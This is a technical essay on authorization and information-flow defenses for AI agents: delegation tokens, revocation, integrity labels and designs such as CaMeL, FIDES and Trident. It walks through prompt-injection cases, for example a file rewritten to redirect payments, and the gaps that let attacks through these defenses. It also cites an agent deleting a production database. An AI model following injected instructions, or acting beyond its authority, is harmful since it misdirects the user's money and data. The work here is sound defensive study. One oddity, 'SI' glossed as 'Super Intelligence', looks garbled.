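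If a person hands off her authority to an agent, the agent can speak for her everywhere, including to the payroll system. Lampson and colleagues advise a handoff only if you trust the recipient as much as yourself. People who give an agent their password grant it the same authority but leave less evidence, because a handoff creates a signed statement.

Compound principals keep the information that impersonation discards, and can do so over several steps. In the 1992 system, a file server could receive a request made on behalf of a named user by a particular accounting program, running on a particular operating system and workstation, and its access list could depend on any of these. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes an implementation efficient enough for "a substantial user community", so overhead was not a decisive objection even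 then.

Delegations in the system expired after about 30 minutes unless the delegating party refreshed them. When a user logged out, her workstation discarded a key it needed to refresh the delegation, and soon could no longer act for her. This protected users well but was a problem for jobs that had to run overnight. Lampson and colleagues suggested that a separate, always-available program could refresh the credentials for such jobs, but admitted they had not worked out the details. An invoice agent that keeps working after the clerk has gone home needs something similar.

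### From a task to a token

Most companies today handle delegation with tokens, which are signed or secret pieces of data that a program presents to get access. The dominant standard is OAuth, which lets a program use someone's account without having the password. For the invoice agent, delegation could work like this, with the first two steps following OpenAI's guide:

1. The agent proves its own identity. OpenAI treats this identity as a combination of facts, including which software the agent consists of, which running program is doing the work, and which task and session it belongs to.
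2. The clerk's request creates a task token, tied to her and to that running program. The token can state the purpose and limits of the task.
3. The agent takes the task token to an authorization server and asks for another token to use at the payment service.
4. The server checks the request and issues a short-lived token for that service, with no more access than the task needs.
5. The payment service checks the new token, then applies its own rules to the payment.

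*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) standardizes the exchange in steps 3 and 4. A request must include a "subject token" for the person or program on whose behalf the agent wants access, and may include an "actor token" for whoever will use the new token. If the request has only a subject token, delegation is impossible, and the agent gets a token that identifies it as the clerk. If it has both, the server can issue a token that names the clerk as subject and the agent as actor, depending on its policy.

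If the invoice agent passes the payments on to a specialized payment agent, a second exchange can add another layer:

- Subject: the clerk
- Current actor: the payment agent
- Prior actor, nested inside the current one: the invoice agent

This resembles the 1992 compound principal, except that under RFC 8693 a service must base access decisions only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Prior actors are "informational only". If the company learns that someone has tampered with the invoice agent, the payment service can't use that agent's presence in the history as a reason to refuse a payment. The company would have to block the second exchange, when the invoice agent is still the current actor. In the 1992 logic, an access list could leave out any chain that included the invoice agent.

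RFC 8693 also does not tightly link the old token to the new one. Some servers may cancel the new token when someone revokes the old one, but the standard does not require this. The payment agent could therefore still hold a working token after the clerk cancels the task.

Two draft proposals try to fill these gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard permits nested actors but gives no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain, and proposes six formats for doing so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

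### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With token exchange, the agent must request every narrower token from a server. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let the holder add limits without contacting a server. Adding such limits before passing a token on is called attenuation, and it ensures that the receiver never holds more authority than the giver.

A macaroon does this with a chain of calculations. HMAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a short code, from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. Each code serves as the key for the next:

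code₀ = HMAC(secret key, token identifier)
code₁ = HMAC(code₀, "at most $5,000")
code₂ = HMAC(code₁, "paper supplier only")

The payment service creates the token with code₀. The invoice agent receives it with the $5,000 limit and code₁, adds the second limit, and gives the payment agent the identifier, both limits and code₂. The service has the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the code it receives. The payment agent can add a third limit in the same way, but it can't remove the second because it would need code₁, which it never received. Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without holding a secret that would let it create new ones.

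Attenuation limits each receiver separately, so several receivers together can have more authority than the agent that delegated to them. For example, an invoice agent that may spend $20,000 a day could give five other agents a daily limit of $5,000 each. Each limit is lower than the invoice agent's, but together the five agents can spend $25,000 a day. The payment service has to keep a shared total to prevent this.

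The service also has to be able to check each limit. The company's payment service can easily check "at most $5,000", but it has no way to check "only for invoices".

Tallam reports that in a 2026 design combining agent identity with attenuated tokens, each token check took only 0.049 milliseconds and the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. But token checks can't catch a bad payment that is within the agent's limits.

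### Putting the approved action in the token

Traditional OAuth tokens describe access with "scopes", short labels such as "payments". The NIST post *Back to the Future* explains that dissatisfaction with such broad labels led to Rich Authorization Requests. These let a program ask for a specific operation, such as paying $1,900 to the paper supplier for a particular invoice.

A June 2026 draft at the IETF, the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards, would use these requests to obtain approval during a task. A service that receives a sensitive request responds with a challenge. The program takes the challenge to an authorization server, which gets any approval it needs and issues a token describing the approved operation. The program then shows the token to the service as evidence. The draft lists requests made through agents as a reason to seek a person's confirmation.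 In the subscription case, this could have brought the renewal to the finance manager if the payment service had recognized it as sensitive.

After a request enters a company's systems, one service may call another, which calls a third. Transaction Tokens carry the identity of the user, the identity of the running program and the context of the authorization through the whole chain. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) had reached its eleventh revision by July 30, and the working group planned to submit it for final review in December. IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) adds a field for the agent alongside the field for the principal. If an agent works independently, the principal field names the agent itself. Raut (2026) continues this proposal as an individual draft and introduces no new type of token.

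The tokens work within a "trusted domain", such as one company's systems. The payment service can learn from them that the agent was acting for the clerk, but they aren't designed to prove this to an outside bank.

A signed payment mandate can give an outsider better evidence, because it records the person's intent in a form the outsider can verify. The clerk might sign a statement that, until Friday, the agent may pay invoices matching March purchase orders, up to $5,000 each and $60,000 in total. The agent would attach the statement to each request, and the payment service would check the clerk's signature and compare the payment with her terms. In the language of the 1992 logic, the service would no longer have to rely on the agent to quote the clerk accurately. The renewal matches no purchase order, so the service would reject it.

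This depends on someone turning "pay the invoices" into terms that a computer can check. If the agent drafts those terms and the clerk signs the mandate without reading it, the mandate is poor evidence of her intent, even though it reliably shows that she signed. A mandate also can't supply authority she doesn't have. Even if she had knowingly signed one for the renewal, the contract would still need the finance manager's approval.

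### When every step is permitted

Even a correct token at every step may not be enough. Tallam calls the problem of keeping access rules intact while agents delegate tasks, retrieve data and combine results "authorization propagation". In Tallam's example, a company is considering an acquisition, and an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change the target's valuation. One agent divides the work, a second retrieves documents, and a third writes the summary. The retrieval agent can read the main collection of deal documents, but not a restricted memo about a possible liability.

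The first difficulty is deciding how much authority to give each agent. If every agent inherits everything the analyst can do, most will have far more authority than they need. If each uses only its own permissions, the work may be impossible, or an agent may reach documents that the analyst could not open herself. Tallam proposes that each access require both the analyst's permission and the agent's own. This gives the right result for the memo, because the retrieval agent can't open it, whatever the analyst's rank. But the summary will then omit a liability that might matter a great deal. Tallam points out that the analyst may have the right to a partial answer, but nobody should present it to her as complete.

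Combined results are harder to control, because checks on individual documents can't detect what the documents reveal together. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless but together violate the security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. A company can forbid particular combinations of data, but only those it thinks of in advance, and agents may discover new sources as they work. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved.

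Authority can also lapse while the agents are working. Suppose the analyst leaves the deal team at noon and the summary is ready at one. If the system checked her access only at the start, it would deliver the summary. If it checked at each retrieval, it would stop partway through, perhaps leaving work to undo. If it checked before delivery, it would withhold the summary after all the work was done. Tallam treats the choice as a policy decision for the company. For confidential documents, it seems sensible to check both at each retrieval and before delivery, since each check misses changes that the other would catch.

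Tallam observed a failure of this kind, with no attacker involved, on a commercial AI platform whose gateway was supposed to restrict each user to one workspace. When the gateway failed to connect a session to the workspace, it fell back to the user's general access, and later requests reached material outside the intended boundary. In a related fault, the software reported that a user had entered a workspace when the restriction had not taken effect. The engineers fixed the gateway by making the request fail if the restriction failed. The observations come from a single platform owned by Tallam's employer, but the mistake is easy to make because falling back keeps the product working.

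### Revoking a fast agent's access

Expiry dates limit how long someone can misuse a token after the company decides to revoke it. How much damage this allows depends on how fast the holder works:

unauthorized actions ≤ speed × token lifetime

With the 30-minute lifetime from the 1992 system, a clerk who enters a payment every two minutes could make at most 15 more payments, while an agent that makes two payments a second could make 3,600.

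*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes instead limiting how many times an agent can use a token. If a token allows 50 uses and the agent has already made 20 when the company revokes its access, it can make at most 30 more. It then has to ask for a new token, and the server refuses. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't exceed it.

Parakhin simulated a sales agent that performs 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and loses its authorization at the very start:

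| Method | Unauthorized operations |
|---|---|
| Token expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Agent rechecks its access every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Server announces the revocation, with a delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| Token allows 50 uses | 50 |

The simulated agent works at a constant speed, so these results mostly confirm the arithmetic. A more informative second simulation has ten bank agents in a chain of delegation, each with a 50% chance of acting in any tick. Unauthorized operations averaged 29.9 with expiry, 32.3 with the limit on uses and 14.9 when the revocation was announced. The limit did no better than expiry because the tokens had only 20 ticks left when the bank revoked access, and agents this slow take a long time to use up their 60 operations.

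A company can give a token both an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. The stricter limit then caps the number of unauthorized actions. Limiting uses requires extra checks with the server. With 50 uses per token, the agent has to contact the server once every 50 operations, and with 10 uses, once every 10. The count also has to be stored where the agent can't change it, or a compromised agent could ignore the limit. The limit applies to each token, so ten agents with 50 uses each could perform 500 operations between them.

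Parakhin acknowledges that a limit on uses restricts how many actions an agent takes, not how much harm they do. Fifty payments of $5,000 come to $250,000, and an attacker would choose them carefully. Revocation also can't remove what an agent has learned, so an agent that has read fifty customer records still has their contents.

The deleted Replit database is a poor example of the revocation problem, though Parakhin presents it as one. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an overly broad configuration, under which the agent's access was still valid. Deleting a database may also take only one command, so giving that access a shorter lifetime or limiting it to 50 uses would not have helped. The method suits agents that take many small actions quickly, because stopping them early prevents most of the damage.

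### NIST's project and its warnings

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering a demonstration of how companies can handle agent identity with commercially available products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described the idea in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments until April 2. Their concept paper is mostly questions. How can a company give an agent the least access it needs if nobody can fully predict what it will need? How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action, or convey what it intends? If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?

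The paper favors existing standards. For delegation, it considers OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, which relies on OAuth. It also lists standards for identifying running programs, for creating and removing accounts across systems, and for writing detailed access rules. The first phase covers agents inside organizations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources.

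The later post, NIST's *Back to the Future*, draws on the comments and warns that companies are repeating old mistakes in their hurry to deploy agents:

- People share their own passwords and other credentials with agents. The company then can't tell which of them acted, which is the impersonation problem again.
- Developers give agents permanent keys for outside services. Such a key doesn't prove who is using it, and developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it.
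- Agents receive broad access. Even a tightly limited agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to get further.
- Agents run under a user's local account, which combines impersonation with broad access.

The post adds that frequent requests for human approval do not solve the problem, because people start clicking "allow" without thinking. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the user or system that operates it, and using short-lived tokens that work only for a specific service. A service can also require a program to prove that it holds a matching cryptographic key, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. Companies can do all of this with existing standards.

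The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where it previously used "AI".) The center had published a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources, and was accepting further comments on a rolling basis. It was still using the feedback to decide the project's scope and whether a demonstration was the best approach.

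### Do agents need a new identity system?

NIST's specialists think engineers will build secure systems for agents on established identity standards. They expect the standards to develop, and few of their critics would discard them entirely. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a similar consensus among responses to a separate NIST request for information that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

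Sources disagree about how much existing standards leave out. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) argues that OAuth and related standards don't fully cover chains of delegation, permissions that an agent can carry between organizations, or checks that work offline. It also objects that OAuth can require a person to approve each new connection an agent needs. SpruceID proposes giving each agent a lasting identity, for accountability, and separate short-lived permissions for each task. The agent would carry these permissions as signed credentials, and every chain of delegation would lead back to a responsible person or organization.

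SpruceID sells software for signed credentials, so it has a commercial reason to prefer them. But it proposes a fair test, in which the NCCoE would compare them with ordinary OAuth delegation on security, cost and ability to scale.

Aegis Labs (2026) goes further and argues that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from people and from the service accounts that companies create for software, and need their own authorization model. In a comment on NIST's post, the company Hushmesh gives a different reason for a new architecture. It says an agent is only as trustworthy as the organization that runs it, including its administrators, infrastructure and key handling. When agents from several organizations work together, each inherits the others' weaknesses, and current identity standards do not let outsiders verify most of these dependencies.

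For an agent that works inside one company, NIST has the better case. The dangers it describes come mainly from companies ignoring protections they could already use, and a new architecture wouldn't stop a busy employee from giving an agent a password. Between companies, the critics have a stronger case, and even people who work on OAuth are proposing additions because it records delegation too loosely. Tallam lists seven requirements for agent authorization, including bounded delegation, checks at every retrieval, and rules about which data agents may combine. She finds that no single framework, old or new, meets all seven.

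An OAuth token or a signed credential could have stopped the $1,200 renewal if it covered only payments for matched invoices, but not if it covered any payment under $5,000. The choice between them would matter more if the supplier's own agent negotiated with the company's, because the company would then have to judge a chain of delegation that began in the supplier's identity system. NIST's project has left that case for later.

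## Tracking which inputs influenced an agent's action

Signed tokens can show the payment service that the agent was acting for the clerk, but not that a supplier's email led it to act, because they record who passed on authority and not what the agent read. To represent influence, a system can give each piece of data an integrity label that records how far the company trusts the data's sources. The labels follow the data as the agent reads, summarizes and decides, and the payment service can check them along with the permission.

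### Biba, Denning and noninterference

Kenneth Biba set out the basic rules in 1977, in a report for the US research organization MITRE. He gave every actor and object an integrity level. If i(x) is the level of x, the strict version of his policy has three rules:

- An actor s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), so it never takes in anything less trustworthy than itself.
- It may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s), so it never alters anything more trustworthy.
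- It may call on another actor s′ only if i(s′) ≤ i(s), so it can't get a more trustworthy actor to do the altering.

The third rule would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but only by preventing customers from running the compiler. The first would stop a trusted invoice agent from reading suppliers' emails. Biba also described a milder policy, under which an actor may read anything but then drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Under this policy, the agent could open a supplier's email but couldn't pay anyone afterwards.

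Dorothy Denning's lattice model of 1976 describes how labels combine. It orders them by a relation ⊑, read as "may flow to", and an operation ⊔ (the join) gives the label for anything made from two sources. The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted:

T ⊑ U  and  T ⊔ U = U

Trusted data may go anywhere, untrusted data may not go where a rule requires trusted data, and a mixture of the two is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a finer lattice, in which a label is the set of people who could have written the data and joining two labels takes their union. A summary of the clerk's note and a vendor's email would have the label {clerk, vendor}, which comes close to a list of who influenced it.

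In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, the property that such labels are meant to secure. Let t be the trusted inputs, u and u′ any two versions of the untrusted inputs, and A the trusted actions that result:

A(t, u) = A(t, u′)

Changing the untrusted inputs must not change the trusted actions. This requirement compares two runs, so nobody can confirm it by watching only one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so for an agent the comparison has to be between probability distributions over actions.

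An invoice agent can't satisfy this equation and do its job, because the amount it pays is supposed to come from the supplier. Even "pay if an invoice has arrived" violates the equation. Costa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about secrets. Under strict noninterference, an agent that had read anything confidential couldn't use any tool with publicly visible effects.

Endorsement relaxes the equation at chosen points by deliberately treating data from a less trusted source as trusted for a stated use. For instance, the company might let an email determine whether an invoice counts as "new", "corrected" or "disputed", and treat that one word as trusted. With n possible words, the email contributes at most log₂ n bits, or about 1.6 bits for these three, and it can't supply any text of its own.

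### Labels on an invoice payment

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the paper supplier's March invoice. The agent takes the amount from the supplier's email and the bank account from the company's vendor record. The payment tool checks each part of the call separately:

| Part of the call | Source | Label | Rule at the payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice to pay | Clerk's request | T | must be T |
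| Bank account | Vendor record | T | must be T |
| Amount | Supplier's email | U | may be U, up to $5,000 |

Costa and colleagues label the tool and every argument in such a call, roughly as pay:T (account:T, amount:U). If the email adds that the supplier's bank details have changed and the agent uses the new account, the call becomes pay:T (account:U, amount:U) and the tool refuses it. If the supplier inflates the amount from $1,900 to $2,900, the tool pays. The third rule is an endorsement, by which the company accepts that suppliers can influence the amount within a limit.

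For the $1,200 renewal, the agent could take both the account and the price from the company's own records, so every value in the call would be trusted. But if the vendor's reminder email prompted the payment, it influenced which action the agent chose, so the call is pay:U (account:T, amount:T) and the first rule blocks it. To detect this kind of influence, a system has to label decisions as well as data. In a conventional program, the system tracks conditions, so everything inside "if the email mentions a renewal" takes on the email's label.

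An input can influence an action without supplying any of the data used in it. If a clerk asks an agent to pay whichever supplier wrote last, the agent takes the account number from a genuine record, but an email determines which record it uses. A system that labelled only the account number would miss the email's influence.

Correct labels don't give the agent authority to act, though. If the agent renews after reading only the company's own contract file, all three labels are T and the tool pays for a contract that the finance manager never approved.

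### Two models, one without tools

The simplest way to keep untrusted text away from decisions is to split the agent in two. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern". A planning model reads the clerk's request and chooses the tool calls, but never sees untrusted text. A reading model sees the emails but has no tools. For the March invoice, the planner might write:

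1. Fetch the paper supplier's latest email and store it as #1.
2. Ask the reading model for the amount due in #1 and store it as #2.
3. Look up the supplier's account in the vendor records.
4. Pay #2 to that account.

The planner never receives the contents of #1 and #2. An injected instruction to pay a reseller reaches only the reading model, and the most harm that model can do is return a false amount.

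This split alone stops many attacks. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports this result for AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and workplace-chat environments, where testers plant prompt injections in the data the agent reads. The banking part pairs each of 16 tasks with each of nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary. In the other 47, the plan may already contain what the attacker needs, and the split gives little protection.

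It can fail in the easier cases too. In one task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two test runs, the planner wrote a program that had a command for each tool and could carry out any instructions in the file. The planner had read nothing untrusted, but its program let the file's contents determine which actions to take.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds tracking to the split. The planner turns the user's request into a program before any data is fetched. As the program runs, an interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks those records. The design aims to guarantee that untrusted data can't alter the program and can reach a tool only as that tool's policy allows. Its developers left a formal proof to later work.

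Garby and colleagues found several gaps in the tracking. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result counted as trusted. Another gap, of a type known since the 1970s, lets a program reveal whether a bank balance is high:

1. The program sets two flags, and both are public.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, it clears the first flag.
3. If the first flag is still set, it clears the second.

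CaMeL marks a flag as secret only when the program changes it under a secret condition. If the balance is high, the program skips the change in step 3, so the second flag stays set and keeps its public label. The program can then email the flag to anyone, even though it reveals that the balance is high. Any monitor that updates labels only on the branch a program takes has the same problem with integrity labels.

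FIDES, the 2025 system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner keep making decisions after it receives tool results. Each message, tool choice and argument has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. When a result would lower the planner's integrity label or raise its confidentiality label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still read the stored result, but its later decisions carry that result's labels.

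It can also send the reading model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no. A policy may allow actions based on such an answer, since one bit cannot contain an injected instruction. The email could then trigger a payment but not set its terms.

FIDES guarantees that every executed tool call satisfies the policy on labels. For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It prevents the agent from copying secret data to a public place, but an observer may still learn something about that data by seeing which tools the agent calls.

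### LLMbda: a proof for every program

Garby and colleagues responded to the gaps in CaMeL with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value and every conversation with the model has a label. If untrusted text enters a conversation, the model's replies become untrusted, as does any code in them. A program can read an email in a separate conversation and then discard that conversation, so programmers can build the two-model split themselves.

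The main theorem is a form of noninterference, and it covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. A computer has checked the proof. The theorem makes one exception: hidden or untrusted inputs may affect whether a program finishes. If two runs differ only in those inputs and fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, their visible results can differ by at most

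Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

where Δ is the statistical distance between the two distributions of results. For programs that always finish, the distributions are identical.

The theorem applies in full only to programs that endorse nothing. Endorsement is an explicit command in LLMbda, so a reviewer can find each place where a program relaxes the rule. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can never cause secrets to leak.

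The researchers wrote an agent called Randori for their tests. Agents often repair their own code after an error, but an error message can contain text from an attacker, which would taint the next attempt. Randori therefore tests and repairs its code on a simulated bank until the code works, and only then runs it on the real data. The planner may include endorsements, but it must choose them before it sees anything untrusted.

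Programmers can get some of the same protection from an existing language. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) requires an agent to write its programs in a language with strict types. Before each program runs, a checker rejects it if it breaks the rules. In the paper's example, an agent compiles a bibliography, and the function that writes to the file accepts only entries of type "trusted". Only the function that fetches entries from an approved database can produce that type, so the agent can sort and filter entries but can't invent one. A company could protect its bank accounts with a type that only the vendor-record lookup can produce.

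### SPA: checking the whole plan first

An agent with a memory can read an attack one day and act on it the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which includes an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

SPA keeps the label with the saved data. On Tuesday the planner receives only a description of what it saved, such as "invoice details", and writes a complete plan from that. Before any tool runs, a checker applies Biba's rule for integrity and a matching rule for secrecy to every step. Steps inside a condition take on the condition's label. If any step fails, SPA rejects the whole plan and gives the planner no feedback, so an attacker can't use the rejections to steer a second attempt. The payment doesn't go through because the saved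 account number still has its U label.

SPA would also reject the legitimate March invoice. It sets one integrity requirement for each tool, which every argument must meet. If the payment tool requires trusted inputs, SPA blocks any payment whose amount comes from an email. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument, or limited endorsements, as future improvements.

### Trident: a budget for influence

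*Trident* (2026) handles influence on values and influence on choices by different methods. It uses labels for values. In its example, which is almost the same as the invoice case, the payment tool accepts an untrusted amount of up to $5,000, but the account must come from a vendor record. A third model writes the rules for each task from trusted inputs alone, and a reference monitor enforces them. The rules can limit the number of payments to prevent the agent from splitting a large invoice into small ones.

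Trident measures influence over choices in bits. The planner may ask the reading model questions with a fixed set of answers, and the monitor counts each answer against an influence budget, β. Answering "Does this email contain an invoice?" uses one bit, and answering "Which of our three vendors sent it?" uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Whatever the attacker writes, these two questions have only six possible pairs of answers. A second budget, σ, covers what the planner can learn from whether a call succeeded.

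A computer-checked proof shows that, with the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the random choices held fixed, an attacker can select among at most

2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible steps. With both budgets at zero, there is only one sequence, and untrusted text has no influence on which actions the agent takes. The contents of sealed values, such as the amount, don't count towards the total.

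Counting bits is the most direct way to measure influence in any of these designs, but it captures only how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, not how bad they are. A budget of 20 bits allows about a million sequences of calls. Every call must still pass the company's fixed rules, which set the limit on the damage.

### What the tests found

The AgentDojo results below show tasks completed without attacks, first with the label checks off and then with them on, followed by attacks that succeeded with the checks on. The tests used different models and tasks, so differences within a row mean more than differences between rows.

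| Design | Model and tasks | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (rerun by Garby and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, all four environments | 50–65% | 41–59% | 0 |
| Randori, in LLMbda | GPT-5.2, banking | no test | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| SPA | GPT-5.4-nano, all four environments | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0 of 949 |

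Randori's checks don't appear to reduce the share of tasks it completes, but the banking suite has only 16 tasks, and the 75% completion rate has a margin of error of almost 19 points. With two other models, Randori completed 75% and 64.6% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded. Without the ability to endorse, those rates fall to 62.5% and 54.2%.

SPA's checks added little security in this test because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks. With the checks off, 0.4% of attacks succeeded, all of them on the task that tells the agent to follow instructions in a file. Turning the checks on stopped those attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks were a weak test of delayed injection,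 the danger they set out to address.

FIDES's zero compares with 152 successful injections against the same model without any defence. The result depends on labels that Costa and colleagues added, because AgentDojo has none. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no such list of attacks. If it marks a field as trusted and an attacker finds a way to write to it, the checks will let the attack through.

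*Trident*'s main test was a new benchmark of 45 tasks, many of which require the agent to read untrusted text before it can know what to do. *Trident* reports that its agent completed between 54% and 74% of the tasks under attack, depending on the model, and that on average it completed more than CaMeL, FIDES or the other defences tested. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls that the rules didn't cover. But both budgets were too high to have any effect in the main runs, so these scores reflect the rules and the separation of the models more than the limit on influence.

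### Where the guarantees stop

Labels tend to spread because an ordinary agent keeps everything it reads in one conversation, so a single untrusted email makes all its later decisions untrusted. When Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to such an agent without hiding any data from it, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of workplace-chat tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%. Hiding data helps only as long as the planner doesn't read it. In one test, the FIDES planner listed all the chat channels although the user had already named the right one, which lowered its integrity for no benefit.

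Endorsement solves that problem, but when a user tells an agent to obey a document, it also lets anyone who can write the document direct the agent. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan endorsed the file because the task required it. Without endorsement, the system blocked the attack, but it couldn't have completed the same task with an unaltered file either. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers ran into the same case and placed it outside their threat model.

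A person could check each endorsement. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system that shows the user the exact value, its source and the original instruction before the agent can use the value in a sensitive tool. They prove a version of noninterference that accounts for the user's role. If two runs differ only in untrusted data, and the user sees the same displays and makes the same decisions, the agent behaves the same way in both. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what the system displays.

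But a PerMIT endorsement covers only a value and a tool. If the clerk confirms "$1,200" for a paper invoice, the agent may later use that amount in a payment to the signing service without asking her again. A company would want each endorsement to cover one invoice and expire once the agent has paid it.

Labels also don't show whether data is true. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in their system means provenance and authorization, not factual correctness. A vendor record with a typing error in the account number has the label T, as does one that an employee updated after a convincing phone call from a fraudster.

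Untrusted content can also distort an agent's judgment without breaking any flow rule, as Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, point out. They give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads, in one of them, that leading experts consider it the best work in the field. The agent has to read the paper and return a score, so a higher score violates nothing. Qu and colleagues define the property that this breaks. If J(q, d) is the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, and δ is an addition that has no bearing on the right answer, then

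J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

They find that CaMeL fully protects the choice of tools and the flow of data, but does not protect judgment. The equation is also hard to enforce, because someone has to decide which additions are irrelevant. For example, the message "Final notice before we suspend deliveries" might be pressure from a dishonest supplier or a good reason to pay today.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

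Developers can also train the model to resist malicious instructions. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank instructions much as the principal hierarchy does, with the developer's at the top and those in outside text at the bottom. The company doesn't have to label its data, and the training doesn't block legitimate tasks the way a strict flow rule does.

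The instruction hierarchy gives no guarantee, because the model's tendency to follow the ranking is learned and no separate component enforces it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted their methods to the defence defeated a combination of the instruction hierarchy and StruQ, another training method, with a 100% success rate.

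Good results on a fixed benchmark can therefore mislead. In *Trident*'s tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any added defence, but some attacks in the new benchmark succeeded against it. A company can reasonably combine a well-trained model with label checks, since training reduces the number of bad calls the model proposes and the checks don't depend on the model behaving well.

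### How often the agent has to ask

When a call fails a label check, the system can refuse it or ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how often the second happens. Many agents already ask before every consequential action, and labels can show which of those questions are unnecessary. If v is the number of calls in a run that fail the checks, they propose two measures:

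- Human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k. TCR@0 is therefore the share it completes without asking anyone.

Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. FIDES doesn't give its planner the rules, so the planner breaks them by accident. Prudentia's planner receives the labels and each tool's policy, and has to justify opening a hidden value before opening it. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call that depends on it. For an email that lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

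With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Times it had to ask | Completed without asking | Completed with unlimited asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Same agent with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

The first column is the total for the whole benchmark, averaged over five runs. Prudentia did not always beat FIDES. With the older GPT-4o, it had to ask 23.8 times, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without asking. Planning around the rules seems to require a fairly capable model.

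No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed a person's decision and assumed the person would approve them, which is reasonable for tasks without an attacker. They also point out that label checks replace only the questions asked for security reasons. An agent that has misunderstood the clerk can pass every check, so a company may still want someone to look at large payments.

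The count also treats all questions as equal. A person approving one payment checks a supplier and an amount, but a person endorsing an email with ten jobs has to check everything in it, including anything an attacker may have added. If they endorse the email by mistake, the agent can act on all of it without asking again.

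## Human approval and the agent's influence on the approver

When an agent asks for approval, the approver often knows little about the request beyond what the agent has shown her. The agent can then influence the person who is supposed to check it, and the log will contain the same approval whether or not she made up her own mind.

### One approval, step by step

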